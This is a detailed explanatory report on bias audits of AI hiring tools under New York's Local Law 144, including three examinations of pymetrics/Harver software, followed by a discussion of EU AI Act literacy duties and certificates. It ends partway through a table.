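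The two figures can be consistent with each other. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low (nine out of 386), an audit with a full set of 23 ratios would have about a 42% chance of containing at least one low ratio. Low ratios tend to cluster in the same audits, so the real figure would differ, but the two figures do not imply that tools got much worse between the studies. The later sample is also larger, includes the 2024 reports and draws on vendors as well as employers.

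Later papers differ on what the 96% measures. Gerchick and colleagues give it as a share of impact ratios, while *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, gives it as a share of posted audits, as the original study does. *Applied and Filtered* also describes the 391 employers in the sample as "covered" by the law, though the original study's main point was that outsiders couldn't tell which employers were covered.

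### What applicants of unknown sex or race could change

An applicant who doesn't state a race or sex drops out of the ratios, and 83% of the audits reported at least some such applicants. Several had far more applicants with missing information than with complete information. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. Suppose x applicants have no recorded sex or race. If all of them belonged to one group, that group's true selection rate would lie within these bounds:

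selected / (applied + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

The lower bound is a group's selection rate if the tool rejected everyone whose details are missing, and the upper bound is the rate if it advanced all of them. Dividing each bound by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose 400 women and 400 men apply to the retailer and state their sex, and another 100 applicants don't state theirs. The tool advances 200 of the women (50%) and 208 of the men (52%), so the published ratio for women is 0.96.

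| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Lowest rate for women | Lowest ratio | Highest rate for women | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 are women | 200/500 = 40% | 0.77 | 300/500 = 60% | 1.15 |
| 50 are women, as among the known applicants | 200/450 = 44% | 0.85 | 250/450 = 56% | 1.07 |

Only 11% of the applicants are unknown, but under the first assumption the ratio could be above or below 0.8. For very small groups, the published ratio means almost nothing. If ten Native Hawaiian applicants state their race, five of them advance, and 100 other applicants leave the question blank, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

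If all the missing people belong to one group, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure is 28% under the milder assumption that they are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants.

Neither number estimates how many tools break the four-fifths rule. The 70% combines a separate worst case for each group, and those worst cases can't all be true, since the same 100 people can't all be women and all be men. It is best read as the share of published ratios for which a result below 0.8 can't be ruled out, including those already below 0.8 as published. It is a fair test of that because it assumes so little.

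The 28% is the more cautious number to quote about the market, but it also rests on an extreme assumption, that the tool rejected every unknown applicant in the group. The researchers preferred the wider bounds partly because earlier work suggested that people who withhold their details are unlikely to have the same mix of race and sex as people who give them. That seems right, though it doesn't make the most extreme mix likely. Auditors could remove much of the guesswork, because employers should normally know which of the unknown applicants advanced. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish those applicants' results and calculate bounds like these themselves.

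### Green lights and passes

Some auditors and vendors described the results more favorably than the data allowed. A dashboard by the auditor Warden AI for the vendor Beamery marked results green, yellow or red. Every result was green, meaning "clear", although all came from test data. The vendor Sense wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit apparently gave neither the number of applicants in each group nor the number with missing details.

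BABL AI went further and declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, even in audits of the vendor Eightfold's matching software, where most applicants had no recorded race or sex. The researchers found no published BABL AI audit with a failure, but that is weak evidence of leniency. The collection had about seven BABL AI reports, and six of them came from auditing the same three vendors in two successive years, so they covered about four clients. If BABL AI failed one client in five, it would still pass four in a row about 41% of the time.

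The meaning of a pass depends on the criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes the criteria that BABL AI's practitioners designed for the New York law, which cover the client's analysis of adverse impact, its governance and its risk assessment. These criteria are sensible and go beyond what the city requires. But a client could pass much of such an audit by having good procedures, and a job applicant who sees "passed" will probably think it refers to how the tool treats people like her.

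A good overall impact ratio can hide lower ratios at particular hiring stages and for particular kinds of jobs, even when the data are complete. In *Applied and Filtered*, women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the Barcelona agency and 49.8% of those hired, for an impact ratio of about 0.93. At the shortlisting stage, the ratio was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study of tools that passed audits while discriminating by race and role.

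### Incentives, carelessness and vague rules

Much of what Gerchick and colleagues found would have happened even if nobody had a reason to make the client look good. Vague rules are enough to explain most of the opaque data and the exclusion of people from the audits.

Carelessness explains some of the rest. In some audits, a group's published selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. A few of these mismatches look like rounding, but the researchers couldn't explain others. An auditor trying to deceive readers would hardly have disclosed that the scores came from a random-number function. Leaving out the date of first use could help an employer hide a period of unaudited use, but 86% of audits left it out, so most auditors and employers probably just didn't bother to include it, and they were unlikely to be penalised for that.

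Payment by the client may still matter, because clients tend to look for mistakes only when a result is bad. If carelessness were the only cause, mistakes would raise ratios about as often as they lowered them. Anyone with the public dataset could recalculate each ratio from the published counts and check whether the mismatches tend to favor the client. This would test incentives better than anything in the study so far, though it would miss errors in the client's own records.

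The sales claims are the collection's clearest sign of incentives. Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to declare a tool unbiased, so a vendor that does is probably trying to win customers. But the researchers were looking for broad claims and gave examples rather than a count, so the study doesn't show how common such claims are.

The study can't show whether being paid by the client changed the numbers auditors reported. It had no access to contracts, fees or unpublished audits, and no comparison group of audits by auditors the client hadn't chosen. It leaves auditor licensing and "opinion shopping", or hiring whichever auditor gives the most favorable result, to future work.

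Their ten recommendations mostly address problems caused by vague rules. Employers would register each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency would publish all audits, including old ones, on one website in a standard, machine-readable format. Auditors would have better access to the tools, cover more groups such as older and disabled applicants, use cut-offs that match real use, and follow published guidelines when they declare a result good or bad. The researchers think that even all ten together would probably not make audits effective.

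### Evidence since November 2024

No newer collection on this scale seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Applied and Filtered*, from August 2026, still relies on the two earlier studies to describe the New York audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also collected and analysed audits, but to design their firm's compliance software, and their January 2025 paper uses them mainly to draw lessons for lawmakers.

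The State Comptroller's review of 32 companies is the closest thing to a later check. Some of the companies came from the ACLU's list, so the review supports the study's general picture without adding many new audits. Timko and Schmidt, who summarised the review, write for DCI, whose audits make up a large share of the collection.

New audits are still appearing. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tracking Local Law 144 bias audits*, a directory entry last updated in March 2026, lists the ACLU's public tracker as active. Anyone could repeat the 2024 analysis with newer reports, and it would be worth doing to see whether publishers improved after the Comptroller's findings.

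### A checklist for reading a published audit

The retailer may need to read a vendor's audit before it licenses a tool. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law. These checks need only the published summary and a calculator:

- Find out who posted the audit and who hired the auditor. If a vendor posted it, look for the share of the data that came from employers like yours.
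- Check whether the data are historical or test data. If they are test data, find out where they came from, and be suspicious if every group has the same rate.
- Check the dates of the data as well as the date of the audit, since a new audit may reuse old records.
- Work out whether "selected" is good for the applicant. PwC's *Independent bias audit*, the accounting and consulting firm's own page, defines the selection rate to include people who are "assigned a classification", as the city's rules do. That could be a good label or a bad one.
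- Divide the number selected by the number who applied in a few rows, and check that the race and combined tables add up to the same totals.
- Find the highest selection rate in the table, including small groups. If any ratio is above 1, recalculate the others using that rate.
- Find the number of applicants with missing details. For each group that matters to you, divide the number selected by the number who applied plus the missing people, and then divide by the highest rate. If the answer is below 0.8, the published ratio can't rule out adverse impact.
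- For small groups, see whether one or two more people advancing would move the ratio past 0.8. If so, treat it as a reason to ask for more data.
- For a scoring tool, compare the median with the share of applicants you would actually interview. If you interview one in 20, ask for the ratio at that cut-off.
- Ignore "passed", "clear" and green lights until you have found the criteria behind them.
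- Compare the figures with other employers' audits of the same tool. Identical numbers probably come from one shared analysis, so don't count them twice.
- Look for last year's version in a web archive, and save a copy of this year's before someone replaces it.

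## Three examinations of one hiring tool

Since 2020, three teams have examined the hiring software of pymetrics, which the hiring-software firm Harver bought in August 2022. pymetrics paid academics at Northeastern University to check its source code, and *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. In 2025 the audit firm BABL AI checked figures that Harver had prepared for Local Law 144. The academics and BABL AI both passed the tool. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues used records from pymetrics to study four years of the software's recommendations. They calculated results for each job separately and found that the tool disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants in some jobs.

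| | Northeastern University | BABL AI | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Summer 2020 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Who paid | pymetrics | Presumably Harver | No fee from pymetrics |
| Who set the question | The academics, within limits agreed with pymetrics | New York City's rules and BABL AI's own criteria | The researchers |
| Evidence | Source code, records of seven client projects and one full dataset | Harver's results for 2024 and samples of the data behind them | 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022 |
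| Result | Passed, with qualifications | PASS | Adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data |

### From games to recommendations

Applicants play at least 12 short online games, which are supposed to measure traits such as trust, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics asks the client to have 50 to 100 of its best performers in that job play the same games. It then trains a model to distinguish them from a sample of past players in its database, and uses the model to rate each applicant "Highly Recommended", "Recommended" or "Not Recommended". The boundaries are usually at the 70th and 50th percentiles, but clients can move them.

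pymetrics tests each model for bias before releasing it. It runs the model on a separate group of past players, typically more than 10,000, who have stated their race and sex. If the model fails the four-fifths rule, pymetrics retrains or abandons it. Its marketing relies heavily on this step. In a whitepaper for customers, pymetrics (2023) wrote that "we proactively debias each of our algorithms" and compared an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car.

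### An audit with a published contract

pymetrics paid $104,465 for the Northeastern audit, which ran from late March to the end of July 2020. Anyone can check the terms, because Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page links to the contract, the budget and the final report.

The contract's payment terms protected the academics. Pymetrics paid the university a grant in three equal instalments on fixed dates. The last instalment was due within 30 days of the project's end, and the final report within 60 days. Wilson and colleagues write that they had received all the money before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics couldn't withhold any over a bad result.

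Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics had 30 days to review the report and could ask for the removal of proprietary information, but it couldn't edit the findings or stop their publication. If the findings were bad, it could begin fixing the problems during those 30 days and have the report describe the fixes.

The academics also didn't tell pymetrics which tests they would run, though the company knew that they would examine how it built and tested models and that they might use fake data. The academics had considered working for free, but decided that this would set a precedent that excluded auditors without grants and exploited graduate students.

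The $104,465 fee was more than 50 times the $1,950 that one New York seller charges for a bias audit, but a vendor can spread it over its clients. Bommasani and colleagues' data include 156 employers, and the fee divided among them is about $670 each.

### What Northeastern tested

The academics asked whether the code correctly measured compliance with the four-fifths rule, whether models used race or sex directly, whether a client's manipulation or human error could cause the software to pass a biased model, and whether the vendor's preparation of the data could distort the test. pymetrics gave them eight notebooks, files that combine code with its results. One was blank and six came from recent client projects. The academics spent most of their time on the last, which came with a complete set of data.

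They found that the code did what pymetrics said it did. To try to trick it, they imagined a dishonest client who might, for example, have one employee play the games 50 times and submit the results as if they came from 50 people. Each time, the software either failed to produce a model that passed the bias test or produced a fair one despite the bad data.

The academics found that nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from skipping the bias test and releasing the model. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which they considered reasonable.

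When a player skips part of a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median value for all players. Wilson and colleagues found that gaps were more common in some racial groups than others, and that groups often played differently, so the median might misrepresent some of them. They repeated the bias test with other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile. That gives little reassurance to an employer that advances only the top 10% of applicants, because its cut-off is at the 90th percentile.

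### What the academics agreed not to ask

Before starting, the academics agreed not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule, its racial and gender categories, or its practice of testing models after training them. They also didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, which they didn't feel qualified to judge, or the vendor's yearly re-tests of models already in use.

The audit didn't cover combinations of race and sex either. pymetrics was interested in testing them, but federal regulators didn't require it, and the company feared that choosing a less accurate model to meet a voluntary standard could lead to a legal dispute. Local Law 144 audits now include these combinations.

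The largest gap was that the academics examined the vendor's test but did not measure what happened to real applicants. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in their final report to pymetrics, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". This goes a little further than their evidence, because the models had passed when tested on past players whom pymetrics had selected, and real applicants for a particular job might play differently.

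The academics saw this problem and wrote that they couldn't directly audit whether the test group resembled job-seekers. They were somewhat reassured by pymetrics' promise to re-test models on real applicants and replace any that failed, but they had agreed not to audit whether it did so.

### Critics and publicity

The sharpest criticism came from a competitor, BABL AI. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, written by its practitioners, cites the Northeastern audit as an example of outside work "without safeguards against conflicts of interest". This is unfair, because the audit's contract was published, the payments were fixed, and the auditors had the right to publish bad results.

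A stronger objection is that pymetrics helped decide which questions the academics would not examine. Four of the 2021 paper's eight authors also worked for pymetrics, including Frida Polli, who often spoke for the company. According to the paper, these four contributed background and discussion but didn't write or alter the audit's methods or results, and the Northeastern team wrote the final report alone. The academics removed the section on model training from the public version of that report at pymetrics' request.

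Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* raised broader concerns about such audits. It examined early published audits of hiring systems in 2021 and argued that algorithms can make hiring fairer, but that nothing guarantees this without meaningful standards.

The contract also let pymetrics use the university's name and logo in a press release announcing the audit, whatever the audit later found. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reported that, according to Polli, pymetrics had hired Northeastern to audit its tests to ensure they didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender. An employer reading that would probably think the academics had measured the tool's effects on applicants.

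### Harver tests and BABL AI checks

The bank Standard Chartered has posted the 2025 audit for its applicants. The document contains pymetrics' covering text, *Understanding Your Assessment*, and BABL AI's report of 17 July 2025. BABL AI addressed the report to Harver, which presumably paid for it, but the document doesn't include the fee.

BABL AI calls its method a criterion audit, an independent evaluation of whether a system meets a published list of requirements. The auditor can test the system, which BABL AI's practitioners call direct assessment, or judge evidence from tests the client ran, which they call indirect verification.

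BABL AI used indirect verification for Harver. In June 2025 Harver calculated selection rates from its 2024 data. BABL AI then read the documents, interviewed employees, watched some of the calculations and inspected samples of the data. It aimed for "reasonable assurance" that Harver's statements contained no material misstatement. Auditors define reasonable assurance as a high level of confidence short of a guarantee.

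BABL AI's practitioners argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be unable to judge them impartially, but acknowledge that this approach may protect better against rubber-stamping. Verification should catch a false statement or a wrong sum, but the client still designs the test, and the auditor has to decide whether the client's reasons are good enough. Because the criteria are public, a client can prepare for them, whereas pymetrics didn't know which tests Northeastern would run.

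### What a PASS means

BABL AI gave Harver a PASS overall and on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. The governance criteria require the client to name someone responsible for bias and show that this person has carried out defined duties. The risk criteria require a recent assessment that ranks possible harms.

Even the disparate-impact criteria don't require a ratio of 0.8. If a group falls below that level, the client must explain the possible causes, and the auditor can still give a PASS if the explanation is convincing. So a PASS means that Harver tested the tool and documented its work properly. The retailer has to read the tables to find out how each group did.

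BABL AI's description of the final stage may also explain why Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit with a failure. According to the appendix of Harver's report, if the client passes, the auditor drafts the report and certifies the algorithm. If BABL AI follows this literally, a client that fails has no report to publish. The practitioners' 2024 paper, however, describes a process in which the outcome is published whether the system passes or fails.

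### The pooled results

In this audit, applicants counted as selected if they scored above the 50th percentile on the model for their job. Women had an impact ratio of 0.992. Black applicants had the highest selection rate of any racial group, 59.0%, and Asian applicants had the lowest impact ratio, 0.914. Hispanic men had the lowest impact ratio, 0.917, among the combinations of race and sex that BABL AI included. The applicant counts in all three tables add up to 474,711 once people with missing details are included.

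The results excluded Native American women under the city's 2% rule. Their rate, 64.5%, was the highest of any combined group. Men of two or more races had the lowest, 50.6%, for a ratio of 0.78. The exclusion kept this low ratio out of the results, but it was sensible because the data included only 138 Native American women.

Missing data are a bigger weakness. Harver knew the race of 157,198 applicants but not of the other 317,513, so the published racial ratios describe only a third of the people the tool assessed. With so many unknown, the bounds that Gerchick and colleagues proposed couldn't rule out a ratio below 0.8 for any racial group.

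The audit also tested only the default boundary for "Recommended". In 2020 pymetrics was testing its models at both the 50th and 70th percentiles. If Standard Chartered interviews only applicants in the top tier, the report doesn't give the ratio relevant to them. It also doesn't show how many of the 474,711 applied to the bank, or for which jobs.

### "Bias-free" and "fair and unbiased"

BABL AI said it had tested for bias only by race and sex, not by age, disability or any other characteristic. It also said that it had not judged whether the software falls under the New York law and that it "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'". It noted that its work covered only the bias audit, not the law's other requirements, such as notifying candidates.

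In the covering text that applicants see first, pymetrics says that the yearly audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant" and "fair and unbiased". It also says that the tool met "the required standards for fairness", although Local Law 144 sets no such standard. A chart labels ratios from 0.9 to 1 in green as "No Evidence of Bias", and every published ratio falls in that range.

The covering text's main claim is one that BABL AI expressly declined to make, so the text isn't a summary of BABL AI's report. Both are in the same document, and an applicant could find the contradiction by reading to the sixth page of the report, but most will probably stop at the chart.

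BABL AI did more to protect its independence than the city requires. It follows the definitions of independence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and in the code of ForHumanity, an organisation that certifies AI auditors, and it states that its fee doesn't depend on its opinion. But the firm hasn't published its contract with Harver, so readers can't check the terms. The independence rules also don't remove the firm's incentive to keep the client. Its practitioners wrote in their 2024 paper that strict independence rules become a business risk for an auditor when clients can look for an easier one.

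### What appeared job by job

Bommasani and colleagues had no client whose business they needed to keep. pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that includes no fee. The company could review the paper for 30 days and require the removal of confidential company information, but it couldn't veto the findings. The researchers chose their own questions. Their first, which differed from the city's, was whether people who apply to several employers using the same vendor get rejected by all of them.

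The data cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Pooling all the data gave reassuring results much like those in the 2025 audit.

| Racial group | Share recommended, 2018–2022 | Share selected, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| Black | 52.5% | 59.0% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| White | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Lowest ratio among these four | 0.90 | 0.91 |

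They then analysed each position separately, because discrimination is judged job by job under US guidelines. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. They also corrected for the number of positions tested, so that at most about 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms.

Of the 1,746 positions, 772 had enough people of known race to analyse adverse impact on Black applicants. Adverse impact appeared in 82 of those positions (10.62%) with the correction and 136 (17.6%) without it. The rate among the other 974 positions is unknown.

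The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 25.87% of their applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. If the software had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 5.32% of positions, which received 14.74% of their applications.

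Results looked worse for the combinations that Northeastern had agreed to leave out. Nearly 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Grouping positions by type of occupation hid almost all of these differences, as pooling jobs tends to do. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

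### How models that passed could still fail

Northeastern's audit took place in the middle of the period that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Their findings can both be right because pymetrics checked each model on its own group of past players, while the researchers measured outcomes for real applicants. A model can meet the four-fifths rule among past players and miss it among applicants. Results also vary by job because each model learns from staff whom the client chose, so two employers can get quite different models from the same games.

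pymetrics may have caught some of the 82 positions in its own re-tests and replaced the models. The researchers don't report whether it did. If a model had already screened thousands of people by then, the re-test came too late for them.

The study has important limits. The researchers couldn't measure whether the applicants were good or whether the models predicted job performance, which would be central to an employer's defence in court. They knew the race of only about 40% of applicants. They also treated applicants who weren't recommended as rejected. This is plausible when a position attracts 2,404 applications on average, but clients used the recommendations in different ways. The findings may also not apply to software that reads CVs, because pymetrics assesses applicants with games.

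### Rejected everywhere

On their original question, the researchers found that about 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates were higher than they would have been if each decision were independent. In a simulation that ran 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But an applicant would need about 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of one recommendation, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

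For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, in which rejections looked independent. The comparison is weaker than it seems because the fictitious applicants were about equally appealing by design. Real applicants differ, and any test that measured a real skill would reject some of them repeatedly. The finding still matters to someone who thinks five employers are giving her five separate chances. Some employers shared a model, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days.

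An impact ratio can't detect this because it compares groups at one stage of hiring and doesn't track individuals across employers.

### Why the 2025 audit could still be right

The 2026 study doesn't show that BABL AI or Harver got the 2025 audit wrong. The study's data end in December 2022, whereas the audit covers 2024, and the models and the mix of clients have probably changed. The study also used a model score of 0.5 as its cut-off, while Harver used the 50th percentile. Black applicants had the lowest pooled rate of the four groups in the study and the highest in the audit. This might mean that Harver improved its models, but it might equally reflect different jobs or a change in who states their race.

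The study shows that pooling hid differences between jobs in a widely used tool, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to look for them. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their advice to measure each position separately may contradict the city's guidance on pooled data. BABL AI's published criteria don't call for ratios by job either. Harver could therefore pass its audit every year without anyone outside the company learning whether the pattern from 2018 to 2022 has continued.

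Harver could settle the matter by repeating the calculation separately for each job in its 2024 records. It would have less trouble with small samples than most employers do. If a position still attracts about 2,400 applications and a third of applicants state their race, roughly 85 of those who do would be Black, which is enough for a rough ratio. Before licensing the tool, the retailer could ask Harver for the ratio for its own kind of job at the boundary it plans to use.

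### Replies, and the price of openness

Neither Harver nor BABL AI appears to have replied publicly to the study by early December 2026, but their earlier statements suggest what they might argue. Polli told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a "minimum standard for avoiding bias" and that most common hiring practices fail it. If so, a tool that fails it in a tenth of positions could still be fairer than what it replaced. Bommasani and colleagues can't test this because they have no record of how the same employers would have chosen without the software. But the argument doesn't support pymetrics' claim to have removed the bias beforehand.

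BABL AI could reply that it audited what the law requires. Its practitioners had complained in 2024 that those requirements limit what an audit can achieve.

pymetrics was unusually open. It let academics read its code and publish the results, then gave other researchers 4.2 million records that they used to produce the most damaging evidence about its product. Vendors that shared nothing have avoided findings of this kind. The researchers worry that their paper will discourage other companies from sharing data. Their own access ended in December 2025, and the agreement required them to delete the records within 24 hours, so outsiders can't recheck the results without Harver's help. They suggest that legislators consider making hiring vendors give researchers access, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

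## Buying and judging AI literacy certificates

Bias audits examine software, but a recruiter often decides what to do with its recommendations. A recruiter who accepts them all passes on every error the software makes. EU law has required companies to work on their staff's AI literacy since 2 February 2025. The retailer has to decide whether certificates for its recruiters in Amsterdam would help it meet that duty.

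### What the law says now

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers the retailer because it applies to deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems, as well as to providers. Whittaker's *AI literacy*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the original duty to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on the company's behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to know its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

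The Act never defined "sufficient". According to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a paper from the think tank interface, the European Commission also chose not to define AI literacy more closely, which left companies unsure what to do. That probably helped certificate sellers, because a certificate looks like a safe way to meet a vague duty.

The EU softened the duty in July 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The package took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's note *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

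| | Until 26 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Ensure a sufficient level of literacy, to the company's best extent | "Take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", with no definition | None that the company must guarantee |
| What the measures must take into account | Staff's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people affected | The same |

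Lawmakers explained that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of company and added to small companies' paperwork. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. The duty remains, as does the requirement to fit the training to the people and the system.

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4. Their powers began in August 2026, about a week after softer wording replaced the stricter version. Penalties depend on national law. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a 2025 Q&A, suggests that penalties are more likely where there is proof that poor training led to an incident. Someone who suffers harm can also sue under national law, though the Act itself creates no right to compensation.

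### What officials say about certificates

On documentation, the Commission says, "There is no need for a certificate." A company can keep an internal record of its training, and it has no duty to measure what employees know. The Commission does expect a company to make sure its staff have a general understanding of AI, work out whether it provides or only uses AI, consider the risks of its particular systems, and base the training on that. Asking people to read the instructions may not be enough. For example, staff who write advertisements with ChatGPT should know about its specific risks, such as hallucination (false statements that the system presents as fact).

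These answers predate the amendment, but *AI literacy*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the new text and takes the same position. It says Article 4 does not require external certification or standardised training. It also recommends keeping good records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

The retailer could therefore comply by having an experienced recruiter run a session on the screening tool and recording what it covered and who came.

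### What sellers offer

In April 2025 the consultancy Projective Group was selling a two-hour, self-paced course for €100, with a certificate of completion. The course was for "anyone" and had no prerequisites. The practical details on the sales page listed no test, and the page's web address contained the words "eu ai act compliant". Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires companies to take account of what their staff already know and what they use AI for, which a course for anyone can't do. A company could still use the course as part of a compliant programme if it added material about its own AI tool.

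In June 2026 the training company Growth Tribe was promising that its *AI Literacy & Compliance Certificate* gave customers everything they needed to become AI literate and "ensure compliance with the EU AI Act". No seller can guarantee compliance, because it depends on what the customer does with its own staff and systems. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* describes the Commission's public repository of literacy programmes from more than 40 companies and public bodies, and warns that copying them brings no presumption of compliance.

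The courses described in IIO's *Frequently Asked Questions* are free, take about 13 hours in total and have a pass mark of 80%. IIO describes its PDF certificate as documented proof under Article 4, but adds that it isn't accredited. This description is fair, provided the buyer understands that the certificate proves only that somebody took a course and passed its test. The free offer also requires much more work from the learner than the €100 one, so price is a poor guide to rigour here.

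Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026), a company page for people looking for a certificate, states that the law doesn't require one. The page describes the law as of 4 July 2026, and new wording took effect three weeks later. Buyers should check the date on any such page.

Scilife, a software vendor, makes a better sales argument on its blog. *AI literacy in life sciences* predicts that cases about Article 4 alone will be uncommon. The more likely danger is that a regulator already investigating something else will treat a documented literacy gap as an aggravating factor, so "a training record you can produce beats a policy you can quote". This fits the German advice on records, but the retailer can write the record itself.

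### What the certificates measure

| What the seller records | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance or completion | The person opened the course and reached the end | Whether they paid attention |
| Quiz score | They could answer these questions on that day | Whether they apply the answers at work |
| Self-rated confidence | How able they feel | How able they are |
| Performance on realistic cases | They can handle cases like these | Whether they take the same care on a busy day |

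Sellers mostly offer the records in the top half of this table because a website can collect them at almost no cost. Testing people on realistic cases requires writing cases for each job and paying someone who knows the work to judge the answers.

The buyer has its own reason to avoid hard tests. Suppose the retailer tests 40 recruiters properly and finds 12 who can't recognise a bad recommendation. It now has a documented literacy gap, which is what Scilife warns about, and must retrain those 12 or explain why it let them carry on. A completion certificate wouldn't record that gap. The new Article 4 gives the buyer even less reason to test, since a company no longer has to show that anyone reached a particular level. As with bias auditors, a seller that fails many people will probably lose business to one that doesn't.

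Even a pass mark can mean little. If a quiz requires eight correct answers out of ten, someone with a 70% chance of getting each question right passes about 38% of the time on one attempt. With three attempts at fresh questions, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 76%.

### Whether people who feel competent are competent

Researchers also rely heavily on self-ratings. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reports that 13 of the 16 AI literacy scales in a 2024 review asked people to rate themselves, and the other three tested them. Verí then combined three studies that had given the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a knowledge test. The correlations between the two scores were 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The pooled correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both scores follow a normal distribution,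 about 52% of the people who rate themselves in the top half would also score in the top half, compared with 50% by chance.

The pooled figure is less reliable than one would expect from a sample of 2,765. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same questionnaire. The largest carries 77% of the weight, and its reported correlation and p-value are inconsistent with each other. Verí's 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.16.

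A poor knowledge test is an unlikely explanation for the low correlation. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced the 51-question test used in the middle study. According to Verí, scores on that test correlated 0.58 with another knowledge test and 0.04 with self-ratings.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, found much the same among 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers, who completed a self-rating form and a multiple-choice test built around classroom situations. The 12 correlations between parts of the form and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Short scales are imprecise, which lowers correlations, but correcting for this would raise the highest only to about 0.3.

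Zhang and colleagues sorted the teachers into six profiles, including 43 teachers who overestimated themselves and 59 who underestimated themselves. When they analysed teachers with and without earlier AI literacy training separately, they found a group that overestimated itself only among those with training, where it made up 75 of 186. They nevertheless conclude that earlier training goes with fewer extreme mismatches. The teachers weren't randomly assigned to training, so the study can't show that courses cause overconfidence, but it gives buyers reason to distrust a seller whose evidence is that customers feel more capable after a course.

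Some questionnaires do better. Verí describes one with 13 questions about habits, such as checking what an AI system claims. People who scored higher on it judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking exercise with a GPT-based tool. Asking people about their habits may work better than asking them to rate their own ability.

### What a test of competent use would look like

Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, tried to measure applied skill in a US Navy robotics course. Its second group of 13 trainees took six short AI units, each with the same quiz before and after. Their quiz scores rose significantly, but their scores on a general AI literacy test, which the researchers had revised to suit the workplace, did not. A seller that reported only its own quiz results could have advertised the same training as a success.

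The researchers also wrote questions about realistic dilemmas. In one, an AI model predicts landing-gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain only vague phrases such as "mechanical issue", and the trainee must work out how that affects the model. Scores on these questions correlated 0.70 with a written exercise about the trainees' own reasoning and 0.61 with success at training an image-recognition model. For the general test, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.43. The general test correlated more strongly with a third task, collecting a set of images, at 0.51 against 0.39.

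These figures come from ten people, so the 0.61 is consistent with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. The trainees also answered the scenario questions only after the course, so the study doesn't show whether the course improved their answers. It is a useful example of how to design a test, but weak evidence that the test works.

The retailer could build something similar for its recruiters from 20 past applications, including six in which the tool's recommendation is wrong. Experienced colleagues would agree on the right decision for each application.

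| Recruiter | Bad recommendations caught | Good recommendations overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 6 | 0 of 14 | 14 of 20 (70%) |
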